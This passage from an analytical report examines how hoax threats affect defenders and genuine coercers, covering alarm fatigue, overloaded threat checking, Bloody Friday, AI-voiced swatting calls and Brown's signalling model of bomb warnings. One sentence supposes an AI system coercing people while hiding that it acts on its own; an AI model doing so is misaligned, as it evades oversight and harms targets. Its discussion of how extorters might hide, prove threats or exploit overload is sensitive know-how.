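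They estimate that the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35 to 45 percent of those recorded, and that another 8 to 15 percent of recorded casualties could have been avoided if people had kept reacting as they did at first. This doesn't quite prove that people reacted too little, because the estimate leaves out the burden of running for shelter day after day.

### The real threat as a rare target

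Someone who sorts threats is looking for a rare real one among many harmless ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching for a target on a screen miss it much more often when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe miss rates that rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when only the frequency of targets changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92 percent of targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

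Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers could tell them from harmless items just as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

Wanting more evidence when targets are rare can be reasonable, since Bayes' rule also implies that a searcher should be more sceptical then. Even reasonable discounting leads to some extra misses, and whether these are acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does. Dismissing a real bomb threat may lead to many deaths, which is far worse than overlooking a letter on a laboratory screen.

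Immediate feedback enlarged the shift, presumably because a person who hears "nothing there" after every image soon expects nothing. Police get similar feedback from bomb hoaxes, but a company that pays an extorter may never learn whether the threat was real. In some classification experiments without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline items as targets once real ones became rare. An analyst who never learns which demands were real might likewise start to see doubtful messages as real threats, though these experiments did not involve extortion.

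Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found a partial remedy. They took 250 ordinary images, a tenth of which contained a target, and mixed in 50 more with known targets. After participants answered on one of these added images, they were told about its target. Participants then found more of the targets in the ordinary images, without a significant increase in false reports. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. A threat-assessment team could slip realistic exercises into its caseload, but the exercises would need to resemble the threats the team most fears missing.

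### Cost, explanation and recent attacks

People probably keep reacting for longer when reacting takes little time and effort. The Ukrainian finding about time spent under alert offers some indirect support, because a four-hour alert takes more time and effort to obey than a twenty-minute one. But long alerts also cause more strain, so the time and effort may not be why people reacted least in the places with the most time under alert.

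Explaining a false alarm seems to help. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends transparency to reduce scepticism about both the message and its source. People do seem to care about the reason, since most of the tornado survey's respondents who understood the term "false alarm" volunteered a view on whether such a warning was justified. LeClerc also cites research on drivers' warning systems that links tolerance of false alarms to the ability to recognise their cause. A hoax is simple to explain because somebody lied. That explanation clears the police of incompetence and may preserve trust in their next evacuation order, but it doesn't give people a reason to believe the next anonymous caller.

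People can remain willing to respond after many alerts. On 26 October 2024, after a year of near-daily missile alerts, Israel's earthquake-warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards and found that the public remained largely motivated to follow such alerts. People were more forgiving of false missile alerts than of false earthquake alerts. However, the survey recorded only stated willingness, which is easier to give than repeatedly going to a shelter.

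A new reason to feel in danger can make people react more strongly again after their response to alarms has weakened. In Ukraine, people responded about 50 percent more strongly when the government had also issued a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence about Russian operations. Past experience of danger may not have the same effect. In the tornado survey, it made no significant difference to whether people took protective action.

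### Fear after a real attack

Soon after a real attack, hoaxes can frighten people more than they would at other times. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax, a potentially lethal bacterium, to American news organisations and politicians. Drawing on work by the sociologist Randall Collins, Sellnow, Littlefield and colleagues (2009) write in *The Interacting Arguments of Risk Communication in Response to Terrorist Hoaxes* that there were 2,300 reports of anthrax in the United States between 1 and 18 October, or almost 130 a day. Nearly all were false. Some were accidental, and others came from hoaxers who had posted harmless white powder.

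The real letters had just shown that somebody had anthrax and was willing to use it, which raised the odds that any new threat was real, even as the many false reports lowered them. People's fear also did not depend only on the odds. One American living abroad described putting on plastic gloves and using tweezers to remove a copy of *The Economist* from her home, after an embassy email, itself a hoax, warned that some copies were contaminated. But in a poll at the time, 67 percent of respondents thought the media were overreacting to the anthrax threats, and 47 percent thought the public was.

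These figures cannot separate the fear caused by the hoaxes from the fear caused by the real letters. Collins found that hoaxers imitated the attack most when fear was heightened, so false threats may be most common when people are least inclined to discount them. A target is then at particular risk of conceding to a hoaxer and has more reason than usual to ask for evidence. Collins also observed that the intense public mood after an attack fades with time.

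Officials can take a threat seriously without adding to the alarm. In May 2005, New Zealand's prime minister received a letter claiming someone had released foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle, on Waiheke Island. The agriculture ministry suspected a hoax, but it contacted farmers, tested cattle and held daily press conferences. It told the public that the letter was probably false but that the ministry was responding as if the danger were real. No symptoms appeared, and the ministry declared the threat a hoax. Sellnow and colleagues conclude that officials respond best when they challenge a hoaxer's credibility and claims while acknowledging the value of what the hoaxer threatens.

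### Bystanders, defenders and targets

An attack kills more people when bystanders stop reacting, which gives the target more to fear. In principle this increases a genuine coercer's leverage, but probably not by much. If 8 to 15 percent of the recorded casualties in Ukraine were avoidable, weaker reactions made the attacks about 9 to 18 percent more harmful. One hoax for every real threat halves a target's belief in a demand made without proof, and that loss is far bigger than the gain from more harmful attacks. Militants who telephone warnings to limit civilian deaths are worse off if nobody leaves the building.

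A demand has less force when the decision-maker is desensitised, and good evidence may not restore it. Proof will persuade a target that doubts threats because most are hoaxes, but it won't reach a target that has stopped opening threatening emails. The coercer then loses his concession, and the target loses the chance to prepare for a real attack. Desensitised security staff, by contrast, mainly help an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

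The weather studies apply best to official evacuation orders, since someone who hears one faces a similar choice whether the danger is a storm or a bomb. Most hoaxes never reach the public as evacuation orders, because the police or the target receive them first. The news media also filter them. Kent notes in *Bomb and other threats*, a guide for journalists, that some reporters ignore bomb threats that cause no public disruption, partly for fear of making people less sensitive to serious ones.

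An attacker, unlike a tornado, can wait until people have stopped listening to warnings. The past share of false alarms is therefore a less reliable guide to the next deliberate threat than to the next storm, and a weakened reaction may be more dangerous than the tornado figures suggest. But the Israeli survey suggests that people may be slower to lose patience with warnings about human enemies.

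The findings apply least well to a target deciding whether to pay. People can ignore a siren without thinking about it, but a company that receives a large ransom demand will probably discuss it with lawyers and the police. Its decision is then more likely to depend on the odds that the threat is real, and less likely to depend on habit. If hoaxes make the company refuse, discounting is therefore the likelier reason, unless the person who opens the post never passes the demand on.

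## When defenders receive more threats than they can check

Police can take every threat seriously and still miss a real one because nobody was free to check it. Suppose a team can check 40 threats a day and drops any it hasn't reached by midnight. If 200 arrive one day, only one is real, and the team checks them in random order, the real one has a 20 percent chance of being checked.

Sorting the threats before checking them helps a great deal. If the real one ranks above 90 percent of the hoaxes, the team can reach it as long as no more than about 400 threats arrive in a day. But sorting by the wrong signs is worse than not sorting. If the real threat ranks below 90 percent of the hoaxes, the team misses it once more than about 44 arrive, while checking that many in random order would still give a roughly 90 percent chance of reaching it. Sorting also takes time. At two minutes a message,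 one person would need more than thirteen hours to read 400.

### Delays before the limit

Checks can be delayed well before a service is full, because threats don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose the team works around the clock, so that 40 checks a day means 36 minutes for each. If three threats arrive at once, two have to wait. A team that is usually busy half the time soon catches up, but one that is busy 95 percent of the time has only 72 spare minutes a day, so a burst of threats in a single hour can delay its checks until the next day.

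The table uses the simplest standard queueing model, in which one team handles one threat at a time, threats arrive at random, and some checks take much longer than others.

| Threats per day | Share of capacity | Average wait before a check | Chance that a check starts within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 36 minutes | 67% |
| 32 | 80% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 32% |
| 36 | 90% | 5 hours 24 minutes | 17% |
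| 38 | 95% | 11 hours 24 minutes | 9% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 23 hours 24 minutes | 5% |

Going from 36 threats a day to 38 more than doubles the average wait. Above 40, the backlog grows every day. If a caller says that a bomb will explode in half an hour, a check that starts in an hour comes too late to help.

Most police forces have several teams and send them to the most urgent calls first, which shortens the wait for those calls. But hoaxes often come in bursts, which make waits longer. Each check can also take longer when there are many, because evacuations fill the streets that other crews need.

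### Hoax calls in Belfast

In 1971 the head of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), Northern Ireland's police force, reported an average of about twenty bomb hoaxes a day in Belfast. Each meant evacuating buildings and diverting traffic. Brown, who quotes the report, also gives lower counts. The RUC recorded 658 hoax incidents in 1971–72, and the army's bomb disposal unit investigated 572 hoaxes between July 1976 and July 1977. Twenty a day is 7,300 a year, so perhaps most calls never became recorded incidents. The army's figure leaves out hoaxes the police handled alone. In London, a bomb disposal officer recalled that the police received up to 200 hoax calls on some days from 1973 onwards.

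Belfast had many real bombs as well as hoaxes. The RUC counted 15,066 bombing incidents involving actual devices between 1969 and 1998, or about 500 a year. That is close to the number of hoaxes the army investigated in 1976–77. A journalist whose newsroom received warnings told Brown that hoax calls were about as common as genuine ones.

If that is right, each call had about an even chance of being real, and discounting calls could not have reduced the work much. India's aviation authorities could dismiss hundreds of posts with good reason, but a Belfast police force that dismissed half its calls would soon have ignored a real bomb. Officers there varied how thoroughly they searched, but retired officers told Brown they felt bound to look into every warning.

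Each step in relaying a warning could also add delay. A call to police headquarters went to a central control room, then to a regional or divisional one, and then to a dispatcher who told the patrols. A former police intelligence officer told Brown that IRA members watching a target might see policemen nearby doing nothing and suspect them of ignoring a warning that hadn't reached them yet.

### Bloody Friday

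On the afternoon of 21 July 1972, the IRA set off at least 19 bombs across Belfast in about eighty minutes. Twelve exploded within twenty minutes, and six of those within three minutes, according to *Bloody Friday* (2022) by Paper Trail, a research charity that obtained the British Army's logs. Nine people died and 130 were injured. Some accounts count as many as 27 explosions, partly because they cover a longer period.

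On Bloody Friday in Belfast, the IRA telephoned warnings for most of its bombs. Melaugh writes in *'Bloody Friday', Belfast Friday 21 July 1972* that reports of further devices came in every few minutes. Hoax calls were among them. According to CAIN, the Ulster University archive that hosts Melaugh's timeline, many people believe the hoaxes were a deliberate attempt to weaken the response to the real bombs.

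Some warnings worked. People had already left the area around the Brookvale Hotel when a suitcase bomb exploded there, and nobody was hurt. All nine deaths occurred at two other places.

One was the Oxford Street bus station. Between 2:25 and 2:30 p.m., an army headquarters logged a warning of a 200-pound bomb there. A former soldier later said his patrol did not receive the order to go until 2:40. Soldiers from the same regiment had already closed a junction near the station because of another large bomb, and a third exploded on a nearby bridge at about 2:55. The patrol was still searching the station and trying to clear it when the bomb went off at 3:02, killing two soldiers and four bus company employees. Published timings vary, and the Northern Ireland Office's 1972 news-sheet *Bloody Friday* puts this explosion at 2:48.

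The other was a row of shops on Cavehill Road. At 2:06 p.m. the army logged a warning of a car bomb there, with the car's colour, model and registration number. Neither the army nor the police recorded any attempt to clear the area. The bomb exploded about 69 minutes later and killed three people, including Stephen Parker, a 14-year-old who was trying to get others out of the shops. The army had logged a warning for Limestone Road at about the same time, also with no recorded response, and a woman lost both her legs in the explosion there.

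The army insisted at the time that nobody had given warnings for the fatal bombs. William Whitelaw, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told parliament, "No adequate warnings were given." Official investigators later classified the Cavehill and Limestone Road explosions as attacks without warning, but this contradicts the logs.

People have disagreed ever since about how far hoaxes were to blame. The IRA accused the security forces of failing to act on its warnings, while the RUC pointed to the confusion caused by hoax calls, according to The Irish Times' *Horror of North's worst day of bomb devastation will never be forgotten*. But an RUC officer quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Bomb blitz kills nine people, terrorises city* said that 20 of the 21 bomb scares the police were handling at one stage were real. His figures suggest that real bombs made up most of the load, though hoaxes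 may have been more common at other times that day. Even a few hoaxes could do harm, because a service so close to its limit has no time for another call.

Overload is a plausible reason for the delay at Oxford Street, where ten or fifteen minutes might have been enough to empty the station. It explains Cavehill Road less well. That warning was unusually precise, and it reached the army a few minutes before the first bomb of the afternoon exploded, so there can hardly have been many warnings ahead of it. It may have been lost among later calls, or the army and the police may each have thought the other was dealing with it.

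Some republicans suspected that warnings had been ignored deliberately. Republican News' *bomb warnings were ignored* (2022) reports that in 2001 Brendan Hughes, who had commanded the IRA in Belfast, called the day "a disaster" and said he had feared that the army would let some bombs explode because casualties suited it. When Brown interviewed former IRA members, none could name an occasion when the authorities had ignored a warning. The Cavehill log, published later, shows a warning with no recorded response, but that isn't evidence that anybody wanted people to die.

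Whatever the cause, the deaths did lasting damage to the IRA. According to Brown, moderate Irish nationalists remained hostile to its violence for the rest of the conflict. Donations to Irish Northern Aid, which raised money for the IRA in the United States, fell so far that the organisers complained to senior IRA members about the bombing campaign. Ten days after the attacks, Britain sent thousands of soldiers into parts of Derry that the IRA had controlled, and the IRA's leaders told their members not to resist.

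The IRA needed the police to keep up with its warnings, but it set off too many bombs at once for them to do so. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have welcomed that overload.

### Swatting and AI-generated voices

"Swatting" calls are the false warnings that most trouble American emergency services today. The caller falsely reports a shooting, a bomb or a hostage-taking so that armed police rush to a home, school or other building. Most callers want disruption or revenge and demand nothing from the target.

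The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives figures from a survey the Alliance conducted between December 2025 and January 2026 with APCO, an association for people who work in emergency communications. Of the 766 respondents, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the past year: 473 with one to five, 100 with six to ten, and 68 with more than ten. Another 65 had dealt with none, and 60 could not say. Centres with a swatting problem were probably more likely to respond, so the true share affected may be lower.

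A few calls a year would hardly fill the queue in the earlier example, but swatting still strains a service because each call can occupy so many people. Michigan Public (2023) describes a hoax at a high school in Twin Falls, Idaho, where about 1,200 students hid in classrooms and bathrooms for an hour while police searched both floors three times. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, American schools received more than 850 verified swatting calls in the 2023–24 school year. If each call had disrupted as many students for as long, students would have lost about a million hours in total. That estimate is probably too high, since many schools are smaller, but it leaves out the time of police officers and of parents who rushed to the scene.

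Calls that arrive together do more damage than the same number spread over a year. Neighbouring police forces usually help each other in a crisis, but they have less help to offer if they all receive a call in the same hour. In 2025 one group targeted ten major universities at once. In early 2026 coordinated hoaxes emptied several university campuses, and others forced zoos to evacuate or close. The FBI warned in August 2026 that swatters were moving from private enemies to schools, hospitals, transport centres and other public buildings, often hitting several at once.

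AI can make a false call harder to recognise. In *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, Diaz (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects, with remarkably believable results. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey documented 262 instances of AI-generated voices, which dispatchers noticed because they sounded robotic or flat or used odd phrasing. The count could be too low, because the best imitations would have escaped notice, or too high, because some of the flat voices may have belonged to people reading from a script.

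A false alarm can also reach the police through someone who believes it. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, who received a call from what appeared to be her mother's number. The caller said her mother was being held at gunpoint, and the woman heard a voice like her mother's in the background. She called 911, and officers tracked the phone and stopped a car before learning that it was an AI scam. Closer questioning would not have exposed the hoax, because she believed what she reported.

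These counts show how often hoaxes happen, but not how many people in real emergencies waited longer because of them. Some callers may intend that delay. CISA's *Managing Swatting in Your Center* (2024), a poster for emergency call centres from the American cybersecurity agency, lists diverting police before a larger event as one aim of swatting.

### How emergency services have adapted

American call centres often have to send officers before they know whether a report is true. The Public Safety Threat Alliance describes a "no-fail" rule under which dispatchers treat every report as real until they have proof that it isn't. That protects people in real emergencies, but it also gives each hoaxer a large response. Much of the recent advice is to keep the rule but make the first check quicker.

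One recommendation is for call centres to agree in advance on contacts at schools and large workplaces. While officers are on their way, a dispatcher can then ring someone inside the building and tell the officers whether anyone there has heard a shot. APCO also advises call-takers to ask more detailed questions, alert a supervisor and keep accurate records. The FBI suggests checking whether anyone else has reported the incident, since a real emergency in a public place generally produces several calls, but it warns against relying on any one sign.

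Quicker checks can greatly shorten delays when a service is nearly full. If the team in the table could halve its average check to 18 minutes, the average wait at 38 threats a day would fall from more than eleven hours to about 16 minutes. But a quick check may miss something. For example, a school secretary can confirm that nobody is shooting but can't rule out a hidden bomb.

Sharing records between centres can also save work. The Public Safety Threat Alliance notes that one caller can target five neighbouring counties before any of them realises that the calls are connected. If defenders could trace 160 of 200 daily threats to a known hoaxer, they would have the capacity to check the other 40. However, any real threat they mistakenly attributed to the hoaxer would go unchecked. In the survey, 277 respondents say that no central or outside body tracks their swatting data, and 445 want a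 national database. Overloaded centres tend to neglect their records first, which makes the next wave of hoaxes harder to sort.

Many centres still have no written procedure for swatting. Staff who had practised with swatting scenarios reported more confidence in spotting suspicious calls, but they may not be more accurate, and an overconfident dispatcher could dismiss a real shooting. The alliance that sponsored the survey also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends better call-handling tools and belongs to Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to emergency services.

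### Why overload does little for an extorter

An attacker who has made a threat but mainly wants the attack to succeed can benefit when defenders are overloaded. If his is the only real threat among 200 and the team checks 40 at random, there is an 80 percent chance that nobody checks his. But the overload helps him only while his threat looks like a hoax, because defenders would check it first if they had good evidence that he was serious.

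An extorter needs the target to see that evidence. With 199 hoaxes for each real threat, the target in the earlier example should pay at most $250,000 to meet an unproven demand. Good evidence would raise that limit many times, but it would also give the police a reason to check the extorter's threat first.

Overload can still help an extorter whose bomb the police would otherwise find. If a check always ended the threat, he would get nothing from a target whose defenders could check everything. If they could check only one threat in five, he might average up to $200,000, which is 80 percent of $250,000. That gain is tiny compared with what a believed threat could bring. Someone who holds stolen files gains even less, because searching a building would not have taken them from him.

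In March 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice threatened to detonate a bomb unless an American police dispatch centre paid $10,000, and refused to give any personal information. A real bomber who made the same call would have sounded much like the swatters dispatchers already deal with. That resemblance might have slowed the search for his bomb, but it would hardly have convinced anyone to pay him.

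Overload at the target's end is worse still for an extorter, since his demand may be among the messages that nobody reads.

An extorter could avoid this conflict if he proved his threat to the target alone while the police saw only the hoaxes. The target would then believe him, but the police would not know which threat to investigate. This works only if the target keeps the evidence to itself, as a company might if it feared publicity. If the target promptly shows the evidence to the police, they can put the real threat ahead of the hoaxes.

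## Hiding and denying responsibility among other people's hoaxes

A coercer gains little from a concession if the police arrest him as he collects it. Other people's hoaxes might help him avoid arrest in three ways. Investigators dealing with false threats may not notice his preparations. His message may be hard to trace when it is one of hundreds. If the police do trace it, he may be able to pass it off as a prank, since most such messages are pranks.

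Before making a demand, a coercer with a real bomb mainly needs to hide his preparations, because if the police find the bomb he has nothing left to bargain with. Once he has sent the demand, he needs the message to stay untraceable for longer than a prankster does, because he may have to negotiate, answer questions and collect a payment, while a prankster can send one email and disappear. Denying that he meant the threat becomes useful if the police suspect him, and it works best before anything has happened, because few people will believe he was joking after an explosion at the place and time he named.

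### Attacks that nobody claims

Terrorist groups usually do not claim responsibility for their attacks, even though they might seem to need publicity. Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014) observe in *Lying About Terrorism* that more than half of all attacks have no credible claim. American University's summary of their research, *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks*, reports a much larger unclaimed share. According to the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks worldwide, groups claimed only 12.4 percent of attacks between 1998 and 2011.

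The summary also says that the share fell from 61 percent in the 1970s to 14.5 percent between the late 1990s and 2004. The size of that fall is doubtful. In *Taking Responsibility*, Min counted about 4,000 openly claimed attacks among 30,000 in the same database, and the yearly share never passed 20 percent, so the figure for the 1970s presumably comes from other data. More recent numbers are similar to the 12.4 percent. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026) puts the share at roughly 8 to 13 percent a year from 2018 to 2022. The share then rose sharply, mainly because of the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the fighting that followed.

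Kearns, Conlon and Young describe four kinds of lie:

- In a false claim, a group takes credit for somebody else's attack. It may want to look stronger when its enemies doubt that it can carry out its threats, or to stop a rival from showing its power.
- In a false-flag attack, a group commits the violence and blames a rival.
- In the "hot-potato problem", a group blames a rival for an attack that it did not commit itself.
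- In a lie of omission, a group commits an attack and neither claims it nor blames anyone.

They argue that each lie can serve a group's goals. False flags are hard to study because a successful one looks like the rival's work.

Silence is by far the most common of the four, and it often seems to be a political choice. Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, studied attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2011 and found that groups were less likely to claim attacks on civilians than attacks on military targets. Killing civilians can reduce public support for a group and harden the government's stance against it, and a claim may also prompt security forces to pursue its leaders. Competing claims from several groups were more common for attacks on military targets.

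Staying silent about an attack gives a group only partial protection from blame. Kearns (2021), in *When to Take Credit for Terrorism?*, used data from 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that about half of unclaimed attacks were still attributed to a specific group. If groups claim 12 percent of attacks and half of the rest are attributed to a group, about 44 percent remain unattributed. Some of the attributions may be wrong, and investigators who know which group was responsible may still not know whom to arrest.

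These figures show that attackers often prefer to stay unknown, but not that hoaxes help them do so, since a group can keep quiet whether or not anyone else is lying. Silence also works badly for a group trying to coerce a government, because, as Abrahms and Conrad point out, the government can't address a grievance without knowing whose it is. Separatists with concrete territorial aims are among the most likely to claim their attacks. According to Small Wars Journal, the Baloch Liberation Front claimed 95 percent of its attacks, compared with 29 percent for al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula.

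### What a demand gives away

An extorter who hides his name still has to say what he wants. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that this makes anonymity less useful than it appears. A demand reveals something the sender values, and the target can threaten to damage it without knowing exactly who sent the demand. In Blagden's example, Russia could retaliate for a NATO country's attack on its computers by damaging an interest that all NATO members share, without knowing which member was responsible. He accepts that this could punish innocent parties. Other writers he cites think coercion through cyberattacks doesn't work at all unless the target knows who is responsible.

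Blagden's argument is strongest when few people could want what is demanded. A demand to release a particular prisoner points towards the prisoner's associates. If strangers then send hoaxes making the same demand, the list of suspects grows, though the police can still look hardest at whoever asked first. A demand for money reveals very little about who sent it, even without hoaxes, because almost everyone values money.

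Blackmail also requires the sender to reveal what he holds. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, the political scientist Evan Perkoski contrasts North Korea's hack of Sony with Russia's alleged interference in the 2016 American election. The Sony hackers wanted something from the company, so they had to tell it what they had stolen. Russia wanted to influence events and had little to gain from claiming responsibility.

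Governments can sometimes benefit from refusing to confirm or deny a cyber operation. *#SorryNotSorry* (2021) argues that this makes such operations considerably more useful to states than earlier research had recognised. But the ambiguity puts pressure on a target only if the target can guess who is behind the operation, and an unknown extorter among 199 hoaxers can't count on that.

### Whether people believe a denial

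The "liar's dividend" is the benefit someone gets from dismissing true evidence as fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in discussing deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings. A coercer who calls his real threat a hoax would be seeking the same benefit.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about it, but some participants in two of the experiments watched a video. In four experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed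 how hard it is to know what is true, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote these replies and told participants so at the end.

False claims made in response to written reports raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim. False claims made in response to video reports produced no significant gain in three of four comparisons. The exception was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from blaming opponents shortly after the 2022 elections.

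It is less clear that people believed the denials. In the final experiment, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Earlier experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no significant change. Some participants may have liked a politician who fought back, whether or not they believed the denial.

None of the experiments varied how common fakes were, so they can't directly show that a flood of fakes makes denial easier. The nearest test is the third experiment, which compared the misinformation claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from simply denying the story, which liars could do long before deepfakes.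 Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials, too, may work better now that people expect fakes.

A newer experiment found that false denials bring a large gain against video too. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and told them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 for those who read an apology. Part of that gap may be due to harm from the apology, since apologising concedes the embarrassing point. Greater suspicion that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference.

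These results apply only loosely to threats. Threats often arrive as text, the format in which denials worked best. But a politician needs only the public's goodwill, while a suspected extortionist has to convince detectives who can search his home and computer. Checking also seems to weaken false denials. In one of the American experiments, adding a fact-check removed the politician's gain, though that gain was small.

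A denial may help more in court, where the prosecution must meet a high standard of proof. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns international criminal trials, points out that calling authentic evidence fake can cause delay and costly disputes between experts even if the judges reject the claim. A man charged over a threat might benefit from similar doubts about who wrote the message. He could instead say that he wrote it as a joke, but the experiments did not test that defence, and it may still leave him guilty of making a false threat.

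Deniability also makes a threat less persuasive. If the sender can plausibly say that any prankster might have written the message, the target can reach the same conclusion before paying. The sender then has only an unproven demand, which is the kind that loses credibility fastest when hoaxes are common.

### Proof can lead back to the sender

In the autumn of 2002, two men shot people at random around Washington. *John Allen Muhammad v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Lemons, 2005), a ruling of the state's Supreme Court, reports sixteen shootings, ten of them murders, over 47 days in four states and the capital. The police opened a telephone tip line that anyone could call with any story.

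On 17 October a caller said he was the sniper and that he had also killed two women during a robbery at a liquor store in Montgomery, Alabama. According to the FBI's *The Beltway Snipers, Part 2* (2007), investigators found that a similar crime had occurred there a month earlier, though one of the women had survived. A prankster near Washington would have been unlikely to mention it. But the Alabama police had a fingerprint from an ammunition magazine dropped at the scene. The print matched Lee Malvo, whose record from an earlier arrest mentioned John Muhammad. Investigators searched Muhammad's records and found a description of his car, and the police caught both men after the news media published it.

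The detail that made the caller believable also gave the police their best lead. Other kinds of proof give away less. Suppose a message includes a page from a confidential file. If only 40 employees could open the file, the page is good evidence of a real theft, but it also gives the police a list of 40 names. If the file was on a badly protected server that thousands of outsiders could have entered, the page may be almost as convincing, but it narrows the search far less. Proving a threat can also make the sender's weapon useless. Blagden notes that revealing a cyber capability lets defenders repair the weakness it depends on.

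Hoaxes make it harder for a genuine coercer to prove his threat while staying hidden. If the number of hoaxes per real threat rises from 20 to 200, his evidence has to be ten times as strong to leave the target equally convinced. Stronger evidence usually includes more detail, which gives investigators more to follow up. Hoaxes therefore hide him only as long as he is willing to be mistaken for a hoaxer. An AI system that must also hide that it is acting on its own has even more to lose by giving proof.

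### Showing that two messages have the same author

A sender can sometimes show that he wrote an earlier message without revealing who he is. If one letter contains half of a torn postcard and a later letter contains the other half, the recipient can be fairly sure that the same person sent both, but still not know his name. Militants' code words, which a later section discusses, worked similarly.

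Digital signatures are a stricter version. The sender includes a public key with the first message and keeps the matching private key secret. Anyone can then check whether a later message was signed with that private key, and a hoaxer who copies the wording cannot produce a valid signature.

This matters to a coercer because he may have to prove himself only once. If each piece of proof had an independent 10 percent chance of identifying him, five pieces would have a 41 percent chance of doing so. One piece followed by four linked messages would have a 10 percent chance, plus any added risk from what the later messages revealed.

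The exception is only partial, because a signature shows who wrote a message, not whether the author can carry out the threat. Hoaxers can sign their messages too. If the first message didn't prove that the sender could act, later ones with the same signature don't either, although a link to a known hoaxer would help the police dismiss them. Signatures also let investigators combine what each message reveals about the sender's habits, and a single mistake connects him to the whole series. If they find the secret key on his computer, he will struggle to blame a stranger.

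### Whether a flood of hoaxes hides anyone

Hoaxes should make a sender harder to find if investigators have a fixed amount of time. Suppose the police can trace ten senders a month and choose them at random. They have a 50 percent chance of tracing a genuine coercer that month if there are 20 senders, and a 5 percent chance if there are 200. But if the government responds to the flood by hiring ten times as many investigators, the chance goes back to 50 percent.

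How well someone can hide among hoaxers depends more on the number of senders than on the number of messages. If five prolific hoaxers wrote 199 of 200 threats, the police have only six people to find. In India in 2024, single accounts often threatened many flights, so there were probably far fewer senders than threats.

The police in Karnataka arrested nobody over the state's airline hoaxes, while the Maryland school district reported roughly one arrest for every three bomb threats. India's flood of hoaxes also led to police investigations and new penalties. None of these cases involved anyone known to be making a genuine threat, so they show only how often hoaxers are caught. Someone making a genuine threat might be more careful, or the police might search harder for them.

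A flood of hoaxes is unlikely to help a coercer much as he prepares. False threats may keep detectives busy, but they don't conceal a theft or a stock of explosives, and they can lead to more security in the places he wants to reach, as they did at India's airports.

Any cover that hoaxes provide shrinks quickly once somebody is hurt. If a coercer has carried out his threat, the police can set aside the threats that do not fit the attack and concentrate on the one that does, though they lack this starting point when the attacker sent no message. They also get far more help. Within days of the first Washington shootings, the FBI alone had about 400 agents on the case, far more than would normally investigate any one of two hundred anonymous emails.

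## Whether outside hoaxes make a genuine coercer more honest

A group that plants real bombs can also phone in warnings about bombs that don't exist, and a single call may empty a station. In Brown's model of bomb warnings, enough hoaxes from outsiders can make such a group stop bluffing, even though one more false warning would hardly stand out. A government that had been ignoring warnings may then start to act on them.

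### Brown's model of bomb warnings

The model is a signalling game, in which one player knows something that the other has to infer. The players are a militant group and a government, and the game covers a single occasion on which the group may or may not be attacking. It has four steps:

1. Chance decides whether the group is attacking. The probability is α (alpha).
2. The group, which knows whether it is attacking, either gives a warning or stays silent.
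3. If the group stays silent, an outsider sends a false warning, or prank, with probability ω (omega), the prank rate. The government cannot tell a prank from a warning by the group.
4. The government either responds, by sending police to evacuate and search, or does nothing.

Groups don't really attack at random, as Brown admits. The assumption lets him study when they lie without also explaining why they use violence.

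Six quantities determine what each side gains and loses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Damage from an attack if the government does not respond | The group gains it and the government loses it |
| D2 | The smaller damage if the government responds | The group gains it and the government loses it |
| G | Cost of responding | The government loses it and the group gains it |
| X | Political cost of an attack without warning | The group loses it if it attacks in silence and the government does not respond |
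| Y | Cost of bluffing | The group loses it if its false warning brings a response |
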